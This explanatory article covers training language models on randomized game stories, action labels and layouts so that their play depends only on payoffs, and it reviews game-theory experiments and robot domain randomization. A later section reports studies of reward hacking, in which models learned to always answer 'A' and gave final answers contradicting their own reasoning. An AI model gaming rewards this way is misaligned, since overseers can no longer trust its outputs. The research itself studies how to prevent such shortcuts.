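# Randomizing game framings and labels in training to obtain payoff-invariant policies

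## Games, framings and payoff-invariant policies

Game theory studies situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others choose. Its simplest models consist of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a number, the payoff, for each player at every combination of actions. Researchers have tested large language models on such games for some years and have repeatedly found that the models' choices change with the wording of the game even when the payoffs stay the same. A language model may play a game one way when the prompt describes a meeting of two chief executives and another way when it describes two friends. It may also change its move when the names of the two actions are swapped.

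One proposed remedy is to randomize the stories and action names during training while still basing the reward only on the payoffs. A model that habitually chose actions based on wording would then lose reward in some training games. Only a policy (a rule that maps each prompt to an action) that relied on the payoffs would earn all the available reward.

### A prisoner's dilemma

In a normal-form game, the players choose once, at the same time, and a table lists the payoffs. The table below is a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

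| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An action is a best response if no other action gives a higher payoff against the other player's action. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for the column player, who faces the same payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others'. This game has exactly one, mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point. The dilemma is that each would get 3 if both cooperated.

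Most current models defect in a standard prisoner's dilemma, which is the equilibrium. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot version of the game, and eight defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, mixed the two actions more or less at random. Wording still affected some of the newer models, which cooperated markedly more often when prompts reported how similar the two players' decisions were than when prompts reported how different they were.

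A policy that cooperates under every story and every set of names is as invariant as one that always defects, so invariance doesn't require defection to be the right answer. Some decision theorists hold that a player facing a near-copy of itself ought to cooperate, since the copy will probably do the same.

### When two descriptions are one game

The framing of a game is everything in its description except the payoffs and the rules: the story, the action names, the roles, the order and format of presentation. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give an exact condition for two framings to describe one game. They write a two-player game as $G=(A_1,A_2,u_1,u_2)$, where $A_i$ is the set of player $i$'s actions and $u_i$ gives player $i$'s payoff for each pair of actions. Let $v_i$ stand for player $i$'s payoffs as the prompt lists them. The framing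 is payoff-equivalent to $G$ if there are bijections (one-to-one pairings) $r_1$ and $r_2$, which turn each player's original actions into the actions named in the prompt, such that for both players and any original actions $a$ and $b$

$$u_i(a,b)=v_i\big(r_1(a),\,r_2(b)\big).$$

In plain terms: translate the names back, and the two payoff tables coincide.

Comparing answers across framings requires translating labels back into actions, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one prompt uses J for Cooperate and F for Defect, and another swaps the letters. A payoff-invariant policy that answers F to the first prompt must answer J to the second, because both answers mean Defect. A model that answers F to both prompts defects in the first and cooperates in the second, even though its answers look consistent. A payoff-invariant policy that randomizes must give each underlying action the same probability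 under every payoff-equivalent framing.

The same swap shows how random relabelling is supposed to work in training. If the opponent cooperates half the time, defecting earns (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 points on average and cooperating earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If F means Defect in every training prompt, a model that always answers F earns 2.5, the same as a model that works out its answer from the table, so the reward doesn't favor either. If F means Defect in only half of the prompts, always answering F earns 2.0, while working from the table still earns 2.5.

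Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding any constant, which is called a positive affine transformation, also leaves every best response unchanged. For example, doubling the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 and adding 1 gives 7, 1, 9 and 3. Defecting is still the best response, by 9 to 7 against a cooperator and by 3 to 1 against a defector. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proved that among transformations that operate player by player and strategy by strategy, no others preserve the best responses or the Nash equilibria of every game.

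A rescaled prompt is not a payoff-equivalent framing, because the printed numbers differ, so rescaling is best tested separately, alongside relabelling. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that the theory predicts unchanged play under rescaling only for an agent that cares about nothing except the stated payoffs and does not react to how the numbers look. A person who would betray a partner for a million dollars but not for a cent understands the game but also cares about something the payoff table leaves out.

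### A score for invariance, and what it misses

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also turn invariance into a number. Put the game to a model many times under each framing, translate the answers back into underlying actions, and record how often each action came up. This gives a distribution $\pi_f$ for each framing $f$. The distance between two such distributions $p$ and $q$ is their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

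$$D_{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac{p+q}{2},$$

where $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over draws from $p$ of the logarithm of $p$'s probability divided by $m$'s. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2 when they have no action in common. The robustness score of model $M$ in game $G$ is

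$$R(M,G)=1-\frac{1}{\log 2}\max_{f,f'}D_{JS}(\pi_f,\pi_{f'}).$$

The score is 1 for a model that plays the same way under every framing, and 0 for a model that always defects under one framing and always cooperates under another. Because the formula takes a maximum, the score depends only on the pair of framings under which the model's play differs most, so adding framings can lower it but not raise it. A score of 0.95 over two framings is therefore much weaker evidence of invariance than 0.95 over fifty.

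A policy can also get a perfect robustness score while playing badly. One example is a spiteful policy that always picks whichever action leaves the other player with less. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that action is Defect, which gives the other player 0 or 1 instead of 3 or 4. The policy defects under any story, names or listing order, so it scores 1. If each defection then carries a 2-point penalty, defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while cooperating still yields 3 and 0, so Cooperate becomes the dominant action. The spiteful policy still defects, because defecting still leaves the other player with less. It gets one point less than it would by cooperating, whatever the opponent does, but its robustness score in the new game is again 1.

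This policy lacks payoff sensitivity, meaning that it does not change its action when its own payoffs change. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge the gap and sketch a supplement, a fitted parameter that is zero when the difference in expected payoff between two actions has no influence on the choice. They report no results for it. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) score invariance and payoff sensitivity separately for three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters playing small card, dice and board games. Some of their counts suggest that rigid play is a practical concern. With sampling randomness turned off, the model always took the same action in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which near-equilibrium play varies with the situation, for instance with the card in hand.

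Training has to vary the payoffs as well as the framings. A model trained on a single prisoner's dilemma under a thousand framings could learn the spiteful rule and still get full reward.

### Stories

The best-known demonstration that a game's story affects how language models play it is now dated. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 through four games under five stories each, 300 times per combination. Their prisoner's dilemma paid each player 5 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 2. GPT-4 cooperated in 0% of runs when the story was a business meeting and in about 99% when it was two friends sharing a decision. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed these rates from the published charts.

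Put through the robustness formula, that pair of rates gives GPT-4 a score of about 0.05 in this game. GPT-3.5 moved only from about 9% to 32%, which gives about 0.94, and yet it was the weakest player of the three. In Prisoner's Delight, a game where cooperating is best for both players whatever the other does, it cooperated in just 19% of the business runs. (The scores that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues themselves publish are averages over the four games, after they had deliberately shrunk every effect by 30%. On that basis GPT-4 gets 0.651 and GPT-3.5 gets 0.967.)

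It is hard to tell how much of GPT-4's swing was a mistake, because the stories changed the player's stated goal as well as the setting. The preprint *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) includes the full prompts. The chief executive was told to seek the largest profit for the firm, while the friend was told to choose whatever would most benefit the friendship and fit the friend's own values, with points described as a "subjective score". A player following the friend's instructions has a reason to cooperate that is not in the payoff table. But both prompts ended by asking for the highest possible score in points, so the friend was given conflicting goals. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of framing, and anyone generating stories for training would have to keep the goal fixed as well as the payoffs.

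### The words on the actions

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner experiment that changed one prompt step by step. They used four open models from 2024, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen2.5. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prompt always told it to maximize its own total and answer with one word. The first version gave the game's usual name and stated the equilibrium. Later versions dropped the statement of the equilibrium, replaced the name with a neutral heading, rescaled the payoffs by doubling them and adding 1, and finally called the actions Circle and Square. The table gives the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated, averaged over runs.

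| Prompt | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equilibrium statement removed | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Name removed | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Name removed, payoffs rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The three larger models cooperated at or near 100% as long as the action was called Cooperate. Renaming the actions changed this behavior, while other changes to the prompt made little difference. The smallest model defected in 98% of rounds and seemed to be playing the equilibrium strategy, but it stopped when the game's famous title was removed, even though the payoffs were the same, so its defection had depended on recognizing the game.

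Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then examined the smallest model with a logit lens, which shows what answer the network would give if it stopped at each layer. When the prompt contained the words Cooperate and Defect, the probability of cooperating rose steeply in the late layers, reaching about 0.95 two layers from the output, then fell below one half at the last layer. The late rise disappeared when the labels were Circle and Square. The base version of the model, which had no instruction tuning, showed the rise but not the final drop, so the association between the word and the choice existed before fine-tuning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suspect it comes from the cooperative tone of human writing, though they did not test this. If they are right, fine-tuning with random labels has to undo an association learned in pretraining.

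These results generalize only to a limited extent, because the models are old and answered without reasoning. When the models could reason step by step, their choices became less fixed, and Llama-3 70B almost always defected. This defection is also hard to reconcile with the claim by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos that the final layer's correction tracks how each model plays after reasoning, because the lens reading for Llama-3 70B leaned strongly towards cooperation.

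Models can play poorly even when the actions have neutral labels. On 48 randomly generated games with Circle and Square as the actions, Qwen2.5 72B came close to an exact equilibrium in 42% of the games and Llama-3 70B in none. Removing loaded words from a test eliminates one source of error, but the model may still be unable to use the payoffs. This is a reason to randomize during training as well as evaluation, because the reward in training can teach the model how to use the payoffs.

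### The size of the numbers

Rescaling the payoffs had little effect on the larger models in that experiment, but the payoffs changed by a factor of only two. Han and colleagues tested a much wider range, multiplying all the payoffs by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five commercial models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with the payoffs stated as penalties in a criminal interrogation. The experiment included 10,000 games across five languages and several personas.

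Every model's cooperation rate varied with the scale. The gap between a model's most and least cooperative scales ranged from 0.081 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.636 for Grok 4.20, which cooperated in 91% of its decisions at its most cooperative scale and 27% at its least. Because chance alone would produce some gap, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times, and the shuffled data almost never produced gaps as large as the real ones. When cooperation rates are averaged across all five models, the gap shrinks to 0.154, because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so.

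The biggest shifts came at the smallest scales, where the penalties were fractions. At the scales where no printed penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". This pattern reversed at larger scales for Claude and Gemini but persisted at every scale for Qwen and Grok. The prompt's language also affected the results, but comparisons between languages are unreliable because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties while asking the model to maximize a reward.

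Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found much less sensitivity to scale in a different game, matching pennies. One player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by mismatching, so a predictable player can be exploited and both must randomize in equilibrium. Foster set the base prize at 10, 100 or 1,000 dollars. A tenfold increase changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points, although the changes in individual conditions were larger. The two findings could both hold if the models have trouble with small decimals, since Foster's prizes were all ten dollars or more. Han and colleagues caution that their design cannot separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written. A training set that multiplied its payoffs only by whole numbers could miss the range where models seem to have trouble.

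### Letters and listing order

Experimenters have long suspected that the names and positions of options distort play, and many now shuffle both. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which each trial labels the two options with one of six letter pairs, such as J and F or Q and X, and each round reshuffles their order. Earlier researchers had picked these letters because they don't suggest cooperation or defection.

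Arbitrary letter labels can change which action a model chooses. In Foster's experiments, Qwen3.8 27B, when it had to answer at once, chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 points more often under Z than under W. Gemma 4 31B was more sensitive to position and chose the first-listed action in 78% of its answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a bias towards the letter A that persisted when the labels were swapped. Because models differ in which of these cues affect them, a training set needs many labels, every assignment of labels to actions, and both listing orders.

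Shuffling the order of actions during a test averages out the effect of order on a model's choices, but does not make the model invariant. Foster gives an example from the version of matching pennies in which swapping both players' actions leaves the game unchanged. The equilibrium is to choose each action half the time, and over all prompts every model came close to one half. But with reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action as row player in all 1,440 of its replies. The three frontier models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in at least 348 of 360. None of these models was mixing, and their averages came close to one half because Foster shuffled the order.

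Where the payoffs favoured one action, reasoning mostly overrode the effect of the labels. When Foster raised the row player's prize for one kind of match to eight times the base, all six reasoning models chose the better-paid action in at least 95% of replies. Their play was fairly consistent across presentations and clearly sensitive to payoffs, but it was not in equilibrium, which requires the row player to choose each action half the time at every prize level.

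In the symmetric version, the payoffs give no reason to prefer either action, so a strictly invariant policy must choose each with probability one half. A model that chooses deterministically can only do so by using the actions' letters or positions. Language models are poor at producing such probabilities unaided. When offered a random-number tool, Gemini used it in every decision of this game, Gemma 4 in 98% and Qwen3.8 in 96%. Relabelling can train invariance on games like this one only if the model has a way to randomize, such as this tool.

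## A prisoner's dilemma trained with fixed action labels

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the prisoner's dilemma with one fixed pair of action names, then tested it with others. They wanted to know whether a model can learn moral behaviour from explicit rewards, and ran the label tests mainly as checks. These tests show how much training with fixed labels leaves undetermined about the model's behaviour under other labels.

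### The training runs

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on a game with the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma tabulated earlier (3, 0, 4 and 1). In the main runs, "action1" always meant Cooperate and "action2" always meant Defect. Each prompt contained the payoff table, both players' previous moves, and an instruction to reply with only the name of the action that would get the highest score. Tennant and colleagues left out the name of the game and the words "cooperation" and "defection" to keep the model from retrieving what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. They randomized the order in which the two actions appeared in the text, but not what the names meant.

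Tennant and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes answers more likely when they receive a higher reward than expected and limits the size of each update. Training lasted 1,000 episodes. In the main setting, each episode was five rounds against tit-for-tat, an opponent that copies the model's previous move. The model received a reward of −6 for any answer other than the two action names. For valid answers, they compared several rewards, three of which matter most here.

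| Reward | For cooperating | For defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Game: the model's own points | 3 or 0 | 4 or 1 |
| Utilitarian: both players' points added together | 6 or 4 | 4 or 2 |
| Deontological: a penalty for betraying a cooperator | 0 | −3 if the opponent cooperated last round, otherwise 0 |

In the first two rows, the first number applies when the opponent cooperates and the second when the opponent defects. Whatever the opponent does, defecting earns one point more under the game reward, and cooperating earns two more under the utilitarian reward. Accordingly, the model trained with the game reward ended up defecting nearly all the time, and the one trained with the utilitarian reward settled into mutual cooperation. The deontological model almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated.

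### New names and swapped names

After training, Tennant and colleagues renamed the actions "action3" (Cooperate) and "action4" (Defect). The models behaved much as they did under the original names. They also made similar choices when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. Taken alone, these results suggest that the models had learned something about the game rather than just the two labels used in training.

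In the next test, which supports the opposite conclusion, Tennant and colleagues restored the original action names but swapped their meanings, so that action2 now meant Cooperate. The model trained on its own points still favoured action2. It had learned to choose action2 because it meant Defect, so it now looked very moral. The models trained on moral rewards looked worse because they also kept choosing the label they had learned. A payoff-invariant policy would have switched labels when the meanings changed.

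Choosing by number order would explain both results. In the first test, the new names kept the old numerical order, with the lower number for Cooperate, so a model that had learned "pick the lower number" or "pick the higher number" would pass without using the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues raise this possibility because of how the models answered prompts that had no payoffs. When asked only to choose between action3 and action4 in "a game with another agent", most of the trained models chose one of the two actions over 80% of the time, and the deontological model strongly favoured action3. Making action4 the cooperative action would have separated number order from payoffs, but action3 meant Cooperate in every test with the new names.

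Two other prompts left out the payoffs but gave the model other information about the game. One described flatmates deciding whether to clean, and the other named the prisoner's dilemma and included an instruction to assume the usual payoffs. Choices moved closer to random with both prompts but still leaned in the direction each model's reward had favoured.

Tennant and colleagues also reversed the order of the rows and columns in the printed table. Reversing only the rows or only the columns changed little. When they reversed both, the models trained on the game reward chose Cooperate about as often as they had previously chosen Defect. To the researchers, this suggested that the models had attached meaning to positions in the table. A habit of naming the action in the bottom row cannot fully explain the result, because reversing only the rows would then have changed the choice too.

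### Cooperating when defection helps everyone

Payoff sensitivity was a separate problem. Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four other games, including Iterated Defective Coordination, in which each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if they choose differently. Against an opponent that moves at random, as in these tests, defecting produces a combined 4 points per round on average and cooperating produces 1. Defection was therefore the better choice under the utilitarian model's own training goal, but the model cooperated essentially every time.

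Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the model may have learned to cooperate in general, because mutual cooperation was optimal in the only game it had trained on. The second is that it may have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account. The second explains little here, because a model that ignored the previous move but read the table would still defect. A third possibility is that the model was following the number rule. The test used the new names, so "always cooperate" and "always answer with the lower number" gave the same output.

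The printed prompt for this game also contradicts its payoff table. It repeats a line from the prisoner's dilemma that gives the model 4 points and its opponent 0 for the last round, but this game's table gives both players 0 for those moves. The contradiction may have made the payoffs harder to use. Still, training on one payoff table did not reward the model for learning what to do under another. The choice of training game seems to matter too. *Pedagogical Games* reports that moral fine-tuning on iterated public goods games carried over to unrelated settings, but fine-tuning on pairwise reciprocity games did not.

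### Why following the label earns full reward

Suppose that training draws game $g$ under framing $f$ with probability $P(g,f)$, and let $R(\pi;g,f)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ on that prompt. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{g,f}P(g,f)\,R(\pi;g,f).$$

If $P(g,f)=0$, the term for $(g,f)$ is zero whatever the policy does there. Two policies that behave identically on every prompt with positive probability therefore have the same $J$, even if they do opposite things on all other prompts. This holds for any reward and any optimizer, since the optimizer uses only the training prompts.

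The table below gives the points per round that two rules earn under the game reward. The first rule always answers action2, while the second reads the payoff table and answers with the name of the dominant action.

| Meaning of action2 | Rule | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Answer action2 | 4 | 1 |
| Always Defect | Choose the dominant action | 4 | 1 |
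| Defect in half the prompts | Answer action2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Defect in half the prompts | Choose the dominant action | 4 | 1 |
| Always Cooperate | Answer action2 | 3 | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | Choose the dominant action | 4 | 1 |

The first two rows describe the main training runs, in which the rules tie. The last two describe the swap test, in which the label rule loses one point every round, but only after training is over. If the names are shuffled evenly during training, the label rule loses an average of half a point per round against either move, and so against any mixture of moves.

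A partial shuffle penalizes fixed answers less than an even one. If action2 means Defect in a share $q$ of the prompts, always answering action2 loses $1-q$ points per round on average compared with always defecting, and always answering action1 loses $q$. The better of these two habits loses the most when $q$ is one half. At $q=0.95$ it loses only 0.05 points, a loss that is easy to miss beside the 3-point swings caused by the opponent's move.

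Shuffling the names is also not enough if the rest of the prompt stays fixed. In the swap test, the table still listed Cooperate in the top row and Defect in the bottom row. If Tennant and colleagues had mixed such prompts into training, a model could have earned full reward by naming the action in the bottom row. A designer therefore has to vary the layout independently of the names, and in some games even that leaves some sensitivity to framing unpenalized. Tennant and colleagues did randomize the order in which the text mentioned the actions, so a model that always chose the first one mentioned would have lost half a point per round.

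Tennant and colleagues reversed the action labels in a separate training run, where action1 always meant Defect and the model trained on the game reward against a tit-for-tat opponent. The model cooperated slightly more at the beginning than in the original run, but it also ended up defecting nearly 100% of the time. This rules out the possibility that defection was easy to learn only because of its label. It doesn't show that either model read the payoffs, because always answering action1 earns full reward in the reversed run, just as always answering action2 does in the original. These fixed rules lose reward only when one model has to handle both kinds of prompt.

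Varying the action names from prompt to prompt may make training less stable. Tennant and colleagues also tried A and B, X and Y, 0 and 1, and random strings as action names, and found that action1 and action2 gave the most stable training. They kept each pair fixed within a run, so they did not measure stability when the names vary within a run.

### What settles a tie

When several rules earn the same reward, something other than the reward determines which one the model learns. The deontological model is a small example. In the training game, its reward is the same whether it cooperates or defects after the opponent has defected. During training the model came to prefer cooperation in general, but in later tests with new names it mostly defected after a defection, which satisfies the norm equally well.

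The starting point matters. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealized model that follows rule $i$ with probability $w_i$, where $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$ and training adjusts the scores $\eta_i$. If rule $i$ earns $r_i$, the average reward is $J=\sum_i w_i r_i$, and gradient ascent changes each score at the rate

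$$\dot\eta_i=w_i\,(r_i-J).$$

Suppose rules $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest possible reward $r^*$. The difference between their scores then grows at the rate $(w_i-w_j)(r^*-J)$, which is positive as long as rule $i$ has more weight than rule $j$ and the model still sometimes follows a worse rule. Whichever tied rule starts ahead therefore extends its lead, even though both earn the same reward. Real networks do not consist of a fixed set of rules, but the calculation suggests why a simple habit might come to dominate in a 2-billion-parameter model that must answer without reasoning. Repeating a name is probably easier for such a model than comparing four numbers.

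Barzdukas and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer the same multiple-choice questions in two personas. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B", and "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A prompts alone then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B prompts fell from 40% to zero because the model now always answered as Alice. Performance under an untrained framing can therefore collapse while the training reward improves, even when the task is identical. The researchers had planted the two personas, so the result does not show how often such splits arise naturally.

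A language model's initial preference for one action label most likely comes from pretraining. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, for example, models favored the word "Cooperate" even before instruction tuning. Tennant and colleagues avoided that bias by using neutral names, but the names were numbered, and their order could also influence the model's choice.

A network's architecture can also make it favour one feature over another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent could earn the same reward by looking for red things or for crosses. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs in all. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did, in line with earlier findings about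 convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. When they trained an agent on one object and then on another, it kept some of its attraction to features of the first. The agents worked from pixels, so the preference for shape has no direct counterpart in a text prompt, but the persistence of earlier training plausibly does.

Many training runs also penalize the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty usually grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's answers and the old model's, and Tennant and colleagues used a version of it. Like the reward, it applies only to training prompts. Two rules that give the same one-word answer to every training prompt pay the same penalty, so it cannot break the tie between them directly. Its influence on new framings comes through the network's shared weights. A model that stays close to the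 original on the training prompts has probably changed less elsewhere too, and is more likely to treat an unfamiliar framing the way the original model did. (The penalty could favour one rule over another if the model reasoned aloud, because the two rules would then produce different text.)

Removing the penalty may not change this much. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers already tends towards those closest to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise argues that reinforcement learning preserves older abilities because it uses the model's own answers, not because of the penalty. Staying close to the original model helps only if that model was already consistent across framings; otherwise it preserves the inconsistency.

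### When the shortcut fails to appear

When following the labels and following the payoffs earn the same reward, a model may learn to depend on the labels, but it won't necessarily do so. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, studied the same kind of tie in mathematics. They turned 1,266 school-level problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with the correct answer always at option A, so that solving the problem and always answering A earned the same reward. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

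On a shuffled test, Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 67% right after shuffled training but 26% after fixed training, which left it choosing A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B got 82% after shuffled training and 31% after fixed training. The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate after fixed training and rarely defaulted to A, even though solving the problems had earned them no more reward than always choosing A would have. Presumably they could already solve most of the problems before training, which would have given solving them a head start over the shortcut. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Llama did poorly after fixed training despite having 8 billion parameters.

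Some of the models that collapsed could still do the mathematics. In one answer, Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated that two prices differed by 2 dollars, which was option D, but then answered A. In about 66% of test items, according to a judge model, its reasoning supported the right option but its final answer was wrong. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. If training has rewarded the same label every time, then letting a game-playing model reason about payoffs may not be enough to stop it from following that label.

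Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Spurious Tool Use*, that an agent's reliance on an irrelevant cue depended on which cue it was. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. In some runs, every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that resembled a web-index entry. When the same tag later appeared on simple arithmetic problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Putting code-related tags on the mathematics problems in training created the same imbalance in the data but produced no comparable increase in needless Python use on factual questions.

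Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what the agent had learned. Its accuracy rose on the factual questions but hardly moved on the mathematics, so it never formed a strong habit of using Python that a tag could trigger. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-related tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. If games work the same way, a model would be more likely to use a loaded name such as "Defect" as a shortcut than "action2", and this tendency would grow as the model got better at the training game. These experiments did not test either prediction on games.

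Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by having a second model judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducting 0.5 points from the agent for each unnecessary one. The web-index tag then had no measurable effect on searches. Shuffled labels impose a similar penalty without a judge, because the wrong action in a game already earns fewer points.

Shuffling late may be less effective than shuffling from the start. Mishra and colleagues gave their A-biased models 200 further training steps with the options shuffled. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of questions from other subjects. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), may be partly responsible. It scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt. If a model answers A every time, all its samples for a given question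 are equally right or equally wrong, so the comparison provides no learning signal.

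## Domain randomization, from robot simulators to language agents

A model trained with fixed labels can depend on a detail that holds only in training. Roboticists have long had the same problem with simulators. A robot trained in simulation may depend on the colour of the simulated table or on an exact amount of friction, and then fail on a real table. A common remedy, domain randomization, is to train on many randomly varied versions of the simulator so that the real world looks like one more version.

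### Random textures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks on simulated images to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each image they randomized the lighting, the camera position, the number of distracting objects and the texture of every surface. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checker patterns that looked nothing like real materials. Because the target's colour changed from image to image, the networks had to rely on its size and shape.

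On photographs of real objects, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when the images used fewer than 1,000 textures.

Randomizing textures did not make the detectors robust to distracting objects. When Tobin and colleagues kept the random textures in training but left out the distracting objects, the error on a lone object was 1.5 cm, close to the full method's 1.3 cm. With other objects on the table, the error rose to 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. The equivalent mistake in games would be to randomize the action names but keep the row order fixed.

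### The average and the worst case

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, state the objective formally. Let $M$ be one setting of the simulator, $\nu$ the distribution from which training draws settings, and $V_M^\pi$ the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in setting $M$. Domain randomization looks for

$$\pi_{DR}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\nu}\big[V_M^\pi\big].$$

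The objective $J(\pi)$ for games is of the same kind, with framings in place of simulator settings. This kind of objective rewards good average performance, but a designer wants the policy to perform well in whichever setting it is used in after training. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove a simple lemma that relates average performance to performance in a single setting.

Suppose there are $N$ equally likely settings, and some policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most $C$ in each. The policy with the highest average reward also has the lowest average shortfall, so its average shortfall is at most $C$. Its $N$ shortfalls add up to at most $NC$, and none can be negative, so no single one exceeds $NC$.

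In a prisoner's dilemma where the reward is the model's own points, a policy that reads the payoff table and defects has no shortfall under any framing, so $C=0$. Any policy that reaches the highest possible average reward must then also defect under every framing in training.

Real training only gets close to the highest average, so the factor $N$ matters. With 1,000 equally likely framings, a policy that loses one point per round in one framing and plays perfectly in the rest has an average shortfall of 0.001 points, which is too small to notice in the average reward. A designer should check the reward for each framing separately, or at least for each story and each set of names.

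### A robot hand and automatic widening

Domain randomization requires deciding how widely to vary each feature. At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated this decision in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, begins with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot. It then repeatedly picks one parameter, such as friction or the size of the cube, sets it to one end of its current range, and draws the other parameters at random. The algorithm extends the range at that end by a fixed step if the policy does well enough there on average, and shrinks it if the policy does badly.

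They first tested the method on turning a block to requested orientations, counting consecutive successes up to a maximum of 50. After about 14 days of training, a policy with automatically widened ranges averaged 13.3 successes on the real robot hand, and one with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7. The hand-chosen ranges were at a disadvantage because the researchers had tuned them for an earlier version of the hardware. A longer and larger run with automatic widening averaged 32.0 successes.

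The Rubik's cube was harder. A standard solver computed the moves, and the robot hand had to carry them out. A full scramble took 43 successful face turns and cube flips. The best policy, using a cube with built-in sensors, averaged 26.8 successes and completed the full sequence in two of ten trials. The policy trained with manually chosen randomization ranges averaged 1.8 successes.

The clearest evidence that randomization itself helps comes from the vision network that estimated the cube's orientation. When trained without randomization, its error was 4.0 degrees on simulated images and 128.8 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. In simulation alone, the network that failed on real images seemed better, much as a model that follows labels can seem perfect on its training prompts.

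### Ignoring a feature or adapting to it

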